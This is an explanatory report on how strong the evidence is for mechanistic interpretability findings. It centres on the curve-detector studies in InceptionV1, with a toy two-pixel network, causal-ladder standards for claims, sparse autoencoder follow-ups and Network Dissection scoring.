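# Interpretability Evidence in Vision, Protein and Game-Playing Models Compared with Language Models

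## What does it take for an interpretability finding to be true?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, but an automatic procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can look up why it labels a photograph "cat" or prefers one chess move to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by analysing the network's internal components. They have reported neurons that detect curves in image classifiers, features in protein models that mark binding sites (where a protein attaches to other molecules), and patterns of activity that represent a game-playing agent's plan. The best-known findings come from language models, the systems behind chatbots.

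Findings about images, proteins and games can be compared with facts established independently of the model. Anyone can measure a curve's radius, biologists can determine a protein's shape in a laboratory, and a chess position may have a provably winning move. Concepts studied in language models, such as honesty and politeness, have no comparable measure. Whether such facts make a finding more believable depends on what the finding claims. For example, "the network has a curve detector" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

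### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on them and passes the results on. If the input is a₀, layer *l* computes aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last list is the output. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with every input. The arithmetic multiplies them by weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A neuron, or unit, is a single entry in a layer. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and, in a very common design, outputs zero if the total is negative.

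Many image networks and many board-game networks are convolutional. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, explain that a filter, a small block of weights, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel.

A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network's activity tracks. That part may be one neuron, one channel, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Directions matter because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by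 letting the features overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction itself. It recommends the philosophical terms "content" for what is represented, such as the curve in the picture, and "vehicle" for the part of the network that represents it. The distinction is useful here because the radius of a curve is a fact about the content and doesn't establish anything about the vehicle.

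A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers rely on working assumptions: activations encode the variables of a computation, successive layers combine those variables in circuits, and the circuits together form an algorithm that a person could at least partly follow. Any of these assumptions could be false for a particular network.

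### The tools

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher records the network's activations on many labeled inputs, such as images labeled by whether they contain a curve, and trains a separate small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. "Linear" means that the classifier can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, which limits how much of the problem it can solve by itself.

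A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that represents the first network's activity *a* using a few active features from a large set, then reconstructs the activity from them. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where *z* is the list of feature strengths and *â* is the reconstructed activity. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises high total feature strength, and λ sets the balance between them. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

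Both methods leave the network unchanged. Ablation, by contrast, removes a component or sets it to zero to see how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Steering adds to or scales the activations (sometimes the weights) to push behaviour in an intended direction.

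Researchers score a proposed circuit on its faithfulness. They replace everything outside the circuit with uninformative activity, such as each component's average over many inputs, and measure what share of the network's performance remains. If the full network scores 80 on a task and the circuit alone scores 60, faithfulness is 75%.

### A network with an idle unit

These tools answer different questions, as an invented network small enough to check by hand shows. Its input is an image of two pixels, L and R, each 1 if lit and 0 if dark. It should output 1 when both are lit and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units, P and Q. P copies L, and Q computes L + R − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is Q plus zero times P.

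A probe that predicts from P whether the left pixel is lit will always be right. But deleting P never changes the output, because the weight from P to the output is zero. The network depends on the left pixel through Q instead. An experimenter who had only the probe would be wrong to conclude that P contributes to the answer, even though the probe is perfectly accurate, its predictions can be checked against the image, and the network makes no errors.

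So the representation claim about P, that its activity contains certain information, is true, but the use claim, that the output depends on the information in P, is false. Both claims are true of Q. It equals 1 exactly when both pixels are lit. Deleting it leaves the output stuck at 0, and copying its value from a run with two lit pixels into a run with two dark ones changes the output to 1.

That still leaves the mechanism claim, that we know the steps by which the network computes or applies the information. Suppose a rival network computes the sum S = L + R and the difference D = |L − R| (which two ordinary neurons can produce together), then outputs (S − D) / 2.

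| L | R | P | Q (first network's output) | S | D | Rival's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the four ordinary images. In both, a linear probe on the hidden layer can recover "both pixels lit", and removing the direction the probe found fixes the output at 0. The representation claim and the use claim are therefore true of both, even though the networks compute the output in different steps. That difference changes the output only on images with half-lit pixels. Mechanism matters in practice because it determines what a network does on untested inputs.

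If ablating a part changes nothing, the part may be unused or it may have a backup. Suppose the first network also contains a copy of Q, and its output is the larger of the two values. Deleting either Q or the copy changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the two of them. A circuit consisting of either one alone scores 100% on faithfulness. Redundant pathways in real networks can similarly compensate for an ablated part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this finding under its nickname, the hydra effect.

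### What each claim needs

A probe that does well on fresh inputs is nearly enough to support a representation claim, but a probe can also partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that standard analysis methods identified parts of its brain as predictive of emotion. *The Dead Salmons* describes a similar result in machine learning. When BERT, a language model, is given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe trained on its activations can tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones with non-trivial accuracy. Sparse autoencoders have also found features that look interpretable in networks with random weights.

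Strictly speaking, the representation claim is true of random BERT, because random weights scramble the input without destroying all the information in it, and a probe can recover some of what remains. But the probe's success doesn't show that training put the information there or that the network uses it. The paper proposes a check that takes little extra work, which is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights and see how much of the effect remains.

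Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Probes and sparse autoencoders yield associations, while ablation, patching and steering yield intervention effects.

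Even interventions support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from them. If patching a component changes the output, that component is sufficient to change it under the conditions tested, but it may not be necessary. Successful steering gives the researcher a handle on behaviour, as Joshi and colleagues put it, but the steering direction may blend several concepts or work through a route that the network never takes on its own. Zeroing a unit can also force the network into a state that no real input produces, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, lists such off-distribution interventions among the main limitations of the approach. Convincing evidence that a network uses some information would show that removing the information hurts performance and inserting it helps, with values that occur naturally, and that an equally large push in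 an arbitrary direction does neither.

Researchers are often vague about which claim they are making. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The annotators judged strength by mapping common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the ladder, but researchers may use those verbs out of habit. Joshi and colleagues blame an immature vocabulary and do not call the underlying findings unreliable. Still, a reader who sees "encodes" in an abstract should check whether the researchers ran an intervention.

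None of these tools establishes a mechanism claim by itself. To establish one, a researcher has to name the intermediate quantities, show where each one is represented, show that the connections between them compute each one from the previous one, and give a reason to prefer this account over others that fit equally well. This means reading two weights and a constant for the two-pixel network, but it takes a research programme for a network with billions of parameters.

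### Three things called ground truth

Researchers in the domains at issue here like to say that they have ground truth. The phrase covers three things.

Researchers can check a finding against facts about the input. A researcher who draws a curve with a radius of 60 pixels at an angle of 45 degrees knows those values exactly, and she can draw a thousand more curves, varying one property at a time. Researchers can also use facts about the world that the input does not show and that must be measured or calculated. A protein model receives a string of letters for amino acids, while biologists have worked out the folded structure separately. A chess position shows where the pieces stand, and exhaustive calculation can establish who wins. Records of such facts can be incomplete. If a protein database lacks an entry for a real binding site, a feature that responds to the site will look like a mistake.

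Facts about the network include which algorithm it runs and which parts carry out which steps. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation exactly, but the weights don't come with a label for the algorithm they implement. Researchers have that label only when they put the mechanism there themselves, by setting weights by hand or by planting a chosen algorithm during training. Randomised networks provide a limited form of label, because researchers know they contain no learned mechanism.

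In vision, proteins and games, much is known about the inputs and the world, but these facts don't establish how a network works. We could have a complete theory of curves and still not know whether a classifier detects them as Q does or as S and D do. A perfect record of won and lost positions would not show whether a chess program looks ahead or recognises patterns. Protein models have no advantage over chatbots in this respect. The contrast with language is also a matter of degree, since whether the subject of a sentence is plural is about as settled as the radius of a curve. Labels for concepts like refusal or sentiment are less settled, and Joshi and colleagues remark that interpretability in general lacks true concept labels.

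Domain facts can constrain the name a researcher gives to a feature. Someone who calls a neuron a curve detector is predicting that it will respond to every curve she can draw and not to straight lines. This helps mostly with claims about what a model represents. It can also help indirectly with claims about what the model uses, since a researcher who changes a game agent's internal activity knows from the rules what the agent should do next if the interpretation is right.

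Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) play down the advantage in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They separate domain theory (for a protein model, the biology of proteins) from model theory (how neural networks store and process information). They write that all interpretability requires model theory, but that a minimum of domain theory is enough to start on a protein model; the hope is that biologists will learn from the network. That seems right for finding features, but checking them takes more domain theory. A researcher who hopes to learn new biology from one feature should first have tested others against known biology.

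### Real structure or useful summary

An interpretability finding that has passed every test so far may describe structure inside the network, or it may only be a compact summary that supports good predictions. A tide table, for example, predicts high water very well without describing the pull of the moon. In philosophy, instrumentalism is the view that theories are only tools of this kind, and realism is the view that a successful theory describes what is there. Realist confidence in an interpretability finding is the degree of belief that it describes structure the network really has.

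Confidence in a finding comes in degrees and can differ from claim to claim. Someone may be almost certain that a channel carries information about a game agent's next moves and fairly confident that the agent's choice depends on that information, but have no idea how the agent computes it.

*The Dead Salmons* sides with the pragmatists, for whom explanations are models that people fit to a system for a purpose, but its argument does not require giving up realism. It argues that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which statisticians call identifiability, and that the most common interpretability tasks lack this property. In the two-pixel networks, for example, four images cannot single out the mechanism until a fifth is added. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and how often it arises in real networks with no further evidence to resolve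 it is a large question.

### What a mechanistic explanation has to achieve

Three recent works by philosophers and philosophically inclined researchers try to define success in interpretability. All three require findings to identify causes, not just correlations. They differ on whether there is one right answer and how anyone would know.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the strictest standard. They count an explanation as mechanistic if it concerns the network itself rather than the product around it, is falsifiable, goes step by step from input to output without gaps, and refers to parts that are real. Their example of an explanation that fails the last condition is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The conditions rest on the bold thesis that a network that copes with new inputs already contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computation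 it performs over its learned representations. They call this the "ur-explanation" and hold that it is unique. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's activations.

This standard is much stronger than the faithfulness score for circuits, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class as behavioural because it compares only outputs. The first two-pixel network and its rival are behaviourally faithful to each other on all four ordinary images, but neither explains the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one published account that might meet the higher standard, of a small network trained on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), and concede that some others fit less well layer by layer.

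They adopt three tests for the word "representation" from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting, so that patching in the wrong activity predictably makes the network mistake one kind of input for another. Unit P represents nothing under these tests, even though a probe can recover information from it. The last test is contested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it from its account, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its purposes. But the test is useful for designing experiments because it requires a specific error rather than general damage.

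Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single correct decomposition of a network. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and note that biological mechanisms nest within one another. A neuron firing is one step in an account of the brain but a whole mechanism in an account of ion channels, and neither level is the uniquely true one. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. They still insist that researchers show what an internal part contributes to behaviour. They also warn against treating behavioural experiments as inferior to looking inside, because a part's function can only be seen in what the whole system does.

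The disagreement over uniqueness is smaller than it looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on the precision the interpreter needs, and realism is compatible with true descriptions at different levels. For example, the first two-pixel network detects when both pixels are lit, and it is also true that Q adds the pixels and subtracts one. But Q's rule and the rival's rule can't both be true of the same network at the same level, because only one of them gets the half-lit pixels right. A realist can remain confident when a network has many true descriptions, but not when several incompatible descriptions do equally well on every available test.

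Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for realism on the grounds that successful prediction would otherwise be a miracle. Kästner and Crook focus on method. They compare a trained network to an organism and want researchers to recover its functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour of the whole. They doubt that any single tool is enough for this. Biologists combine strategies, breaking a capacity into sub-functions, assigning those to parts, putting the system back together, and revising as they go. Kästner and Crook think interpretability researchers should do the same. They want to explain the entire system, which none of the image, protein or game studies in this report attempted, though they allow that partial and fairly abstract accounts can be enough for some purposes.

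Kästner and Crook's test case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of that team set the weights of a circuit by hand to follow the algorithm they believed they had found, and its responses closely resembled those of the trained circuit. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a hypothesis passes and would probably have failed had it been false. The strength of the test depends on the second condition. People know for certain how the hand-built copy works, which is rare for a neural network, but they don't have the same certainty about the trained circuit. If the match in responses were the only evidence, the test would be weak, since the two-pixel networks also match each other. The test is stronger because the designer took the copy's structure from the trained network's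 own connections, so far fewer false accounts could have passed.

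## How well tested are the curve detectors in an image classifier?

The hand-built curve circuit was one of many tests that Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI ran on ten neurons in InceptionV1. The neurons are filters in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short). InceptionV1 is a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. The training did not directly reward finding curves. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the ten neurons probably the best-characterised in the network.

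The curve detectors are well characterised partly because the team chose something easy to test. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that researchers broadly agreed image networks contain edge detectors but were much more sceptical about detectors for ears or faces. Curves fall in between. Anyone can draw a curve, and layer 3b is early enough in the network that a person can trace its connections back to the pixels. These ten neurons are therefore a best case, and a poor guide to how well anyone understands a typical neuron. Even so, studying them took the team months instead of the week it had expected.

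The team divided "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

- **Causality:** the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the radius, colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** they have no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** between them they cover every orientation.

All four concern what makes a neuron fire. "Causality" here means the image's effect on the neuron, so even complete success would establish only a representation claim, not a use or mechanism claim.

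### Causality: curves or clocks?

The team bases its causal claim on two methods. One is feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons this produces curves every time, even when the program is also set to make its images differ from one another. Everything in the final image is there because it increased the activation, which is why Olah and colleagues count the result as causal evidence. Feature visualization has wider problems, but the obvious concern here is that an image optimised to an extreme may not show how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

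Many of the ordinary photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379, one of the ten curve detectors, show clocks. The neuron might therefore be responding to clock faces rather than to curves in general, and checking only whether the photographs contain curves would not rule this out.

To rule this out, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among the neurons that feed it. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, so a neuron in the previous layer, 3a, with activation *aᵢ* and weight *wᵢ* contributes *wᵢaᵢ*. The team then used feature visualization to render the 3a features that had contributed most. The pictures showed curves, which suggests that the rim of the clock was exciting the neuron.

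This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The formula isn't quite exact, because an intermediate step between 3a and 3b sets negative values to zero, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their displayed weights ignore this step. The pictures are also made of 3a features, and some of the most important of those are early curve detectors, so a picture built from them will tend to look like a curve.

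A simpler test of the clock hypothesis is to show the neuron a curve with no clock. The team did this too, although they present it mainly as evidence for generality.

### Generality: drawing curves to order

ImageNet photographs contain many kinds of curves, but the curves aren't labeled by radius or orientation. So the team wrote a program to draw curves, varied radius and orientation separately, and recorded how strongly each neuron fired. Neuroscientists have long tested biological neurons this way.

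Plain drawn arcs drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. The arcs that activated them most had about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization images. The drawings contain no dials, numerals or clock hands. They are better evidence for causality than the attribution pictures because the experimenter controlled their content directly.

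The neurons in 3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, but they also respond to a wide range of other radii. Tighter curves excite them over a broader band of orientations, because curves fall between a straight line, which contains no curve orientations, and a circle, which contains all of them. The neurons' responses changed little when the team varied colour or used filled shapes. However, *Zoom In* notes that they respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines stick out at right angles to it, like the teeth of a comb. The team has several possible explanations for this "combing" but doesn't favour any of them.

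The same drawings exposed the most serious weakness in the generality claim. Changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team describes the detectors as fragile and suspects that changing individual pixels, which allows far more kinds of variation than changing orientation and curvature, would reveal worse fragility.

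A swing of several standard deviations still leaves a very strong response near the peak, but near the edge of a neuron's range it can determine whether the neuron fires at all. The claim therefore holds as a description of a strong tendency, but radius and angle do not fully determine the response to any particular curve. The swings come from something in the weights that the name "curve detector" does not describe.

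### Purity: everything else that makes the neuron fire

Tests with drawn curves cannot show what else a neuron responds to, so the team went back to ImageNet images. They concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work was manual.

This neuron fires in about 11% of cases. Its average value before negatives are set to zero is about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. The team sampled images from the whole range of values, including the negative part, not just the top. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Images with values around zero mostly contained straight lines or no curve at all, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A second function would have shown up as a group of unrelated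 images somewhere in this range, but none was obvious.

Cammarata then took a fixed number of images from each band of activation, over 800 in total, and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well, and images that produced strong activations almost always contained a curve.

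The results were less clear when the neuron fired weakly, because Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of those images. When the team made attribution pictures for these, they often found a faint curve, and they suggest that the neuron is better than a person at spotting them. Cammarata also reports that after looking at hundreds of images he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

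The faint curves may well be real, but if researchers settle disagreements between the label and the neuron by looking at a picture built from curve-like features, hardly any image can count against the hypothesis. It would be better to have several people with no stake in the answer label the same images.

These weak cases matter because they are so common. Researchers usually score a detector with a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real curves that it catches. The team decided against publishing a precision-recall curve because strong firing is many orders of magnitude rarer than silence or weak firing, so even a small rate of labelling error among the silent and weak cases would overwhelm the result.

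A hypothetical example shows how much labelling mistakes can distort recall. Suppose the neuron fires strongly at 1,000 out of a million image patches, and 900 of those contain curves. Suppose also that the labeller marks 1% of the other 999,000 patches, or 9,990, as curves. The measured recall of strong firing is then 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. If all 9,990 of those marks were mistakes, the true recall is 100%. The team was right not to report such a figure, but without a reliable one, we can't tell from these photographs how many curves the neuron misses.

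The team instead weighted each activation by its size. If *p(x)* is how often activation *x* occurs, then *x·p(x)* is how much it contributes to the neuron's average output, or expected value. If a neuron fires ninety times with strength 1 and once with strength 100, the single strong firing supplies more than half the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the output of 3b:379.

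The team attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible because the curves are faint, but it is a large share to attribute to error, and the purity claim depends heavily on this explanation. *Zoom In* is suitably cautious, concluding only that any other stimuli must be rare or produce weaker activations.

A further experiment helps explain some of the weak responses. The team drew angles, each made of two straight arms meeting at a corner, and rotated them. The neuron responded along two bands, one for each arm, wherever that arm lined up with part of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, and it grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc. A neuron that adds up evidence for short pieces of a curve should behave this way. Its weak response to edges and corners would then be a side effect of how it detects curves, so there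 is no need to assume it has a second function. However, corners are only one alternative shape, and the team points out that it can't draw them all.

Neuron 4a:406, one layer later, shows that relying on drawings alone can mislead. Its responses to drawn curves suggest an upward-facing curve detector that also behaves confusingly at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and the team concluded that it detects tilted circles in three dimensions.

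### Family: the gaps between orientations

The team tested the family claim by rotating photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the next one's rose, and each neuron's activity rose and fell smoothly around its own preferred angle. So the neurons respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

However, the curve detectors don't quite cover the full circle of orientations. The team's plot of responses to drawn curves has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in 3b respond to curves in two quite different orientations, and the team proposed that these "double curve" detectors help to fill the gaps.

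Four years later, Gorton returned to the question with sparse autoencoders trained on five billion samples of activity from InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoder for 3b had eight times as many features as there were neurons in its input. When Gorton repeated the drawn-curve experiment on these features, some closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations those neurons had missed. The coverage that the team had claimed for ten neurons looks closer to correct when features spread across several neurons are included.

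Gorton also examined a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two that each detected a single curve and one that still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on total feature strength. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This fits the idea that the network stores two separate curve features in one neuron. But the list of features depends on a penalty that the researcher sets, so the number of curve features can't be taken as a count of parts in the network.

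Gorton describes the paper as a very early report, and it offers examples without a systematic defence. All of its evidence concerns what excites the new features, so it leaves open whether later layers use them as separate units. The paper is still a useful outside check on the original team's work, though Gorton did discuss it with Olah. Gorton found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which significantly changed the model's behaviour, and had to correct this first.

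### How the network builds a curve detector

The evidence so far concerns what the neurons respond to, but the team also worked out much of how they produce those responses by reading the weights. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers and gives the stages of that process.

In the first layer, many neurons are Gabor filters, each of which responds to an edge at a particular angle and position, with a particular side darker. A neuron in the second layer combines several of these filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark reversed, so it responds to the edge whichever side is darker, and the edge's exact position matters less.

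The third layer joins short edges into longer lines and very small curves. The fourth layer, 3a, has proper curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way from their preferred one. The team calls this flaw an echo. The detectors in 3b have no echoes.

*Zoom In* explains the step from 3a to 3b most fully. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each 3a neuron to each 3b neuron, with one weight for each relative position. Between an early curve detector and a 3b detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The 3b neuron's activation therefore increases at each point along its preferred curve where an early detector responds to a piece of curve running in the right direction. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from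 one 3b neuron in the family to the next.

The negative weights would also remove the echoes. In an invented example, an early detector gives 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a 3b neuron subtracts the "opposite" detector's output from the "same" detector's. The neuron gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for its own curve and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the opposite curve, and the negative value becomes zero.

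This evidence is very good by the earlier standard for a mechanism claim, because the team can point to the main steps in the network's weights. Few findings about neural networks have been traced to the weights this fully.

The account still covers only the main connections. *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role the team does not understand. Small weights can add up, since a thousand inputs with weight 0.01 can together cancel one input with weight 10. The *Overview* also describes its neuron families as ad hoc human categories. The researchers suspect that some of these are real and have low confidence in others.

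The weights leading out of the curve detectors give some evidence that the network uses them. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, with weights arranged as one would expect if they were assembling shapes from curves. The values of those neurons therefore depend on the curve detectors, but the weights alone don't show how far the final category does. Finding that out takes an intervention. Olah's talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe one on a different neuron. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

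### A copy written by hand

The team then tried to write the algorithm themselves. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. He calls it a clean-room reimplementation, the software term for rebuilding a program from an understanding of how it works, without copying its code. The result has around 50,000 weights, which is manageable because so many neurons are rotated versions of one another.

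In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested hand-built neurons and the model's learned ones on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The two sets responded in roughly the same way.

This shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient. Combining edges into lines, and lines and early curves into full curves, can produce responses like those of the trained network. The check was useful because a program missing an essential step would not have worked, whereas a verbal explanation can omit one and still sound complete.

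Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, goes further, concluding from the resemblance between the two sets of detectors that their decomposition accurately reflects how the trained circuit is organised. He considers the case a textbook example of the strategy that Kästner and Crook borrow from biology.

The resemblance alone can't establish that much, as the two-pixel networks showed, and here the match is approximate and covers only drawn curves. The handwritten detectors also lack the trained ones' tolerance for colour and texture. *Curve Circuits* notes that the trained network's shape neurons take more and more input from texture and colour neurons in later layers. The copy therefore captures the geometry of the algorithm but omits parts that the real circuit needs for photographs.

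Rabiza's conclusion is more convincing as a judgement on the whole case. The main evidence for the mechanism is in the trained weights, which anyone can inspect, and the copy confirms that the pattern people see in those weights does roughly what they say it does. A tougher test would compare the two networks layer by layer, on photographs as well as drawings. Another, which *Zoom In* recommends for circuits in general, is to predict what will change when a weight is edited, and then edit it.

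Another concern is that people who already believed the hypothesis designed nearly all the tests of it and judged the results. The team says it understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. According to the contribution notes, Olah first noticed the family in 2018, Cammarata labelled the photographs, and the two built the artificial network. Their belief could more easily have biased the hand labels and the attribution pictures, which needed someone to decide what counted as a curve. The weights and the drawn curves are fairly safe from this problem because other people can recompute them.

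### Curves in other networks

Curve detectors are less likely to be an accident of InceptionV1, or of the people studying it, if several networks with different designs all learn them. The team found them in every vision model it examined in detail, and *Zoom In* shows examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. *Zoom In* calls this evidence "anecdotal" because nobody had yet made a careful comparison. The combing effect also appears across models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This slightly supports realism, because the name "curve detector" gives no reason to expect combing, so researchers are unlikely to have seen it just because they expected to.

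The closest thing to an independent replication is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), by a separate group. It studied a vision transformer, a very different type of network that cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and annotated thousands of features by hand. In the second layer, they found curve detectors that each responded consistently to a different angle and together covered the full range of angles.

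The group also traced the inputs to one later feature, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features fed a line detector, which fed a curve detector, and curves and lines together fed the final feature. The group describes this circuit as mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1.

The evidence shows only a coarse similarity between the curve circuits in the transformer and InceptionV1. The researchers estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, which approximate the effect of intervening on it. They also averaged each feature's activity over all the patches in the image, which keeps the diagram small but discards position. The most persuasive part of the explanation for InceptionV1 is the spatial arrangement of the positive weights, which trace the shape of the curve. An average over positions can confirm that lines feed into curves, but it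 can't show whether the transformer arranges them in the same way. The paper reports a high faithfulness score of about 94% for its circuits in this transformer, but that score measures how well they account for the network's choice of category and doesn't test the curve circuit.

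## Do other findings about image models stand as firmly?

Most units in an image model lack the two advantages that made the curve detectors a best case, namely short wiring back to the pixels and test images that a program can draw. A unit deep in the network that seems to detect dog heads takes its input from many other units, which researchers would have to explain first. Nobody can write a short program that draws every kind of dog head, so researchers have to use photographs, where heads nearly always come with eyes, fur and the rest of the dog.

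The curve team had difficulty interpreting neuron 4a:406, only one layer later. It looked like a curve detector but actually tracks the tilted rims of cups and pans. It also responds unexpectedly to drawn curves at two other angles, possibly because a tilted circle appears as an ellipse, whose outline bends in several directions. Knowing the exact radius and angle of every drawn curve would not have kept anyone from mislabeling the neuron, because the drawings were arcs of circles and the neuron prefers something else.

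The team calls this a good example of how subjective interpretability can be. In layer 4a, abstract shapes give way to objects, so someone has to decide whether a shape name or an object name fits. Part of that decision can be tested, because a bare ellipse should produce a strong response if "tilted circle" is the right name but not if "cup or pan" is.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

A researcher can test every unit against a long fixed list of concepts instead of guessing which stimuli to try. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection*, treating each whole channel as a unit. They used Broden, a collection of images that people had labelled, usually pixel by pixel, with objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes.

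For each unit *k*, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's activation grid to the size of the image and marks the region *Mₖ* above that level. It then compares this region with *L_c*, the pixels that people labelled with concept *c*, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|

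The sums run over the images. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and name it after the concept that gave that score.

This is a low cut-off. Suppose the images have 200,000 pixels in total, a unit's strongest responses cover 1,000 of them, and lamps also cover 1,000. If the two regions share 77 pixels, the score is 77 / 1,923, or 0.04. Chance would give about 5 shared pixels, so the unit's responses are related to lamps, but 92% of the area it highlights isn't lamp. The score can also understate how selective a unit is. If sky covers 20,000 pixels and all 1,000 highlighted pixels are sky, the score is still only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off didn't change how networks ranked against one another, which is the comparison they mainly wanted. The cut-off matters more to someone who reads "lamp detector" as a description of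 one unit.

A score of 0.5 would be much better evidence. If the highlighted region and the concept's region were the same size, each would have two-thirds of its pixels in the other. That would support a claim about what the unit's strongest responses represent. It would not show what the other 99.5% of positions look like, which property of the lamp excites the unit, or whether the network uses the result.

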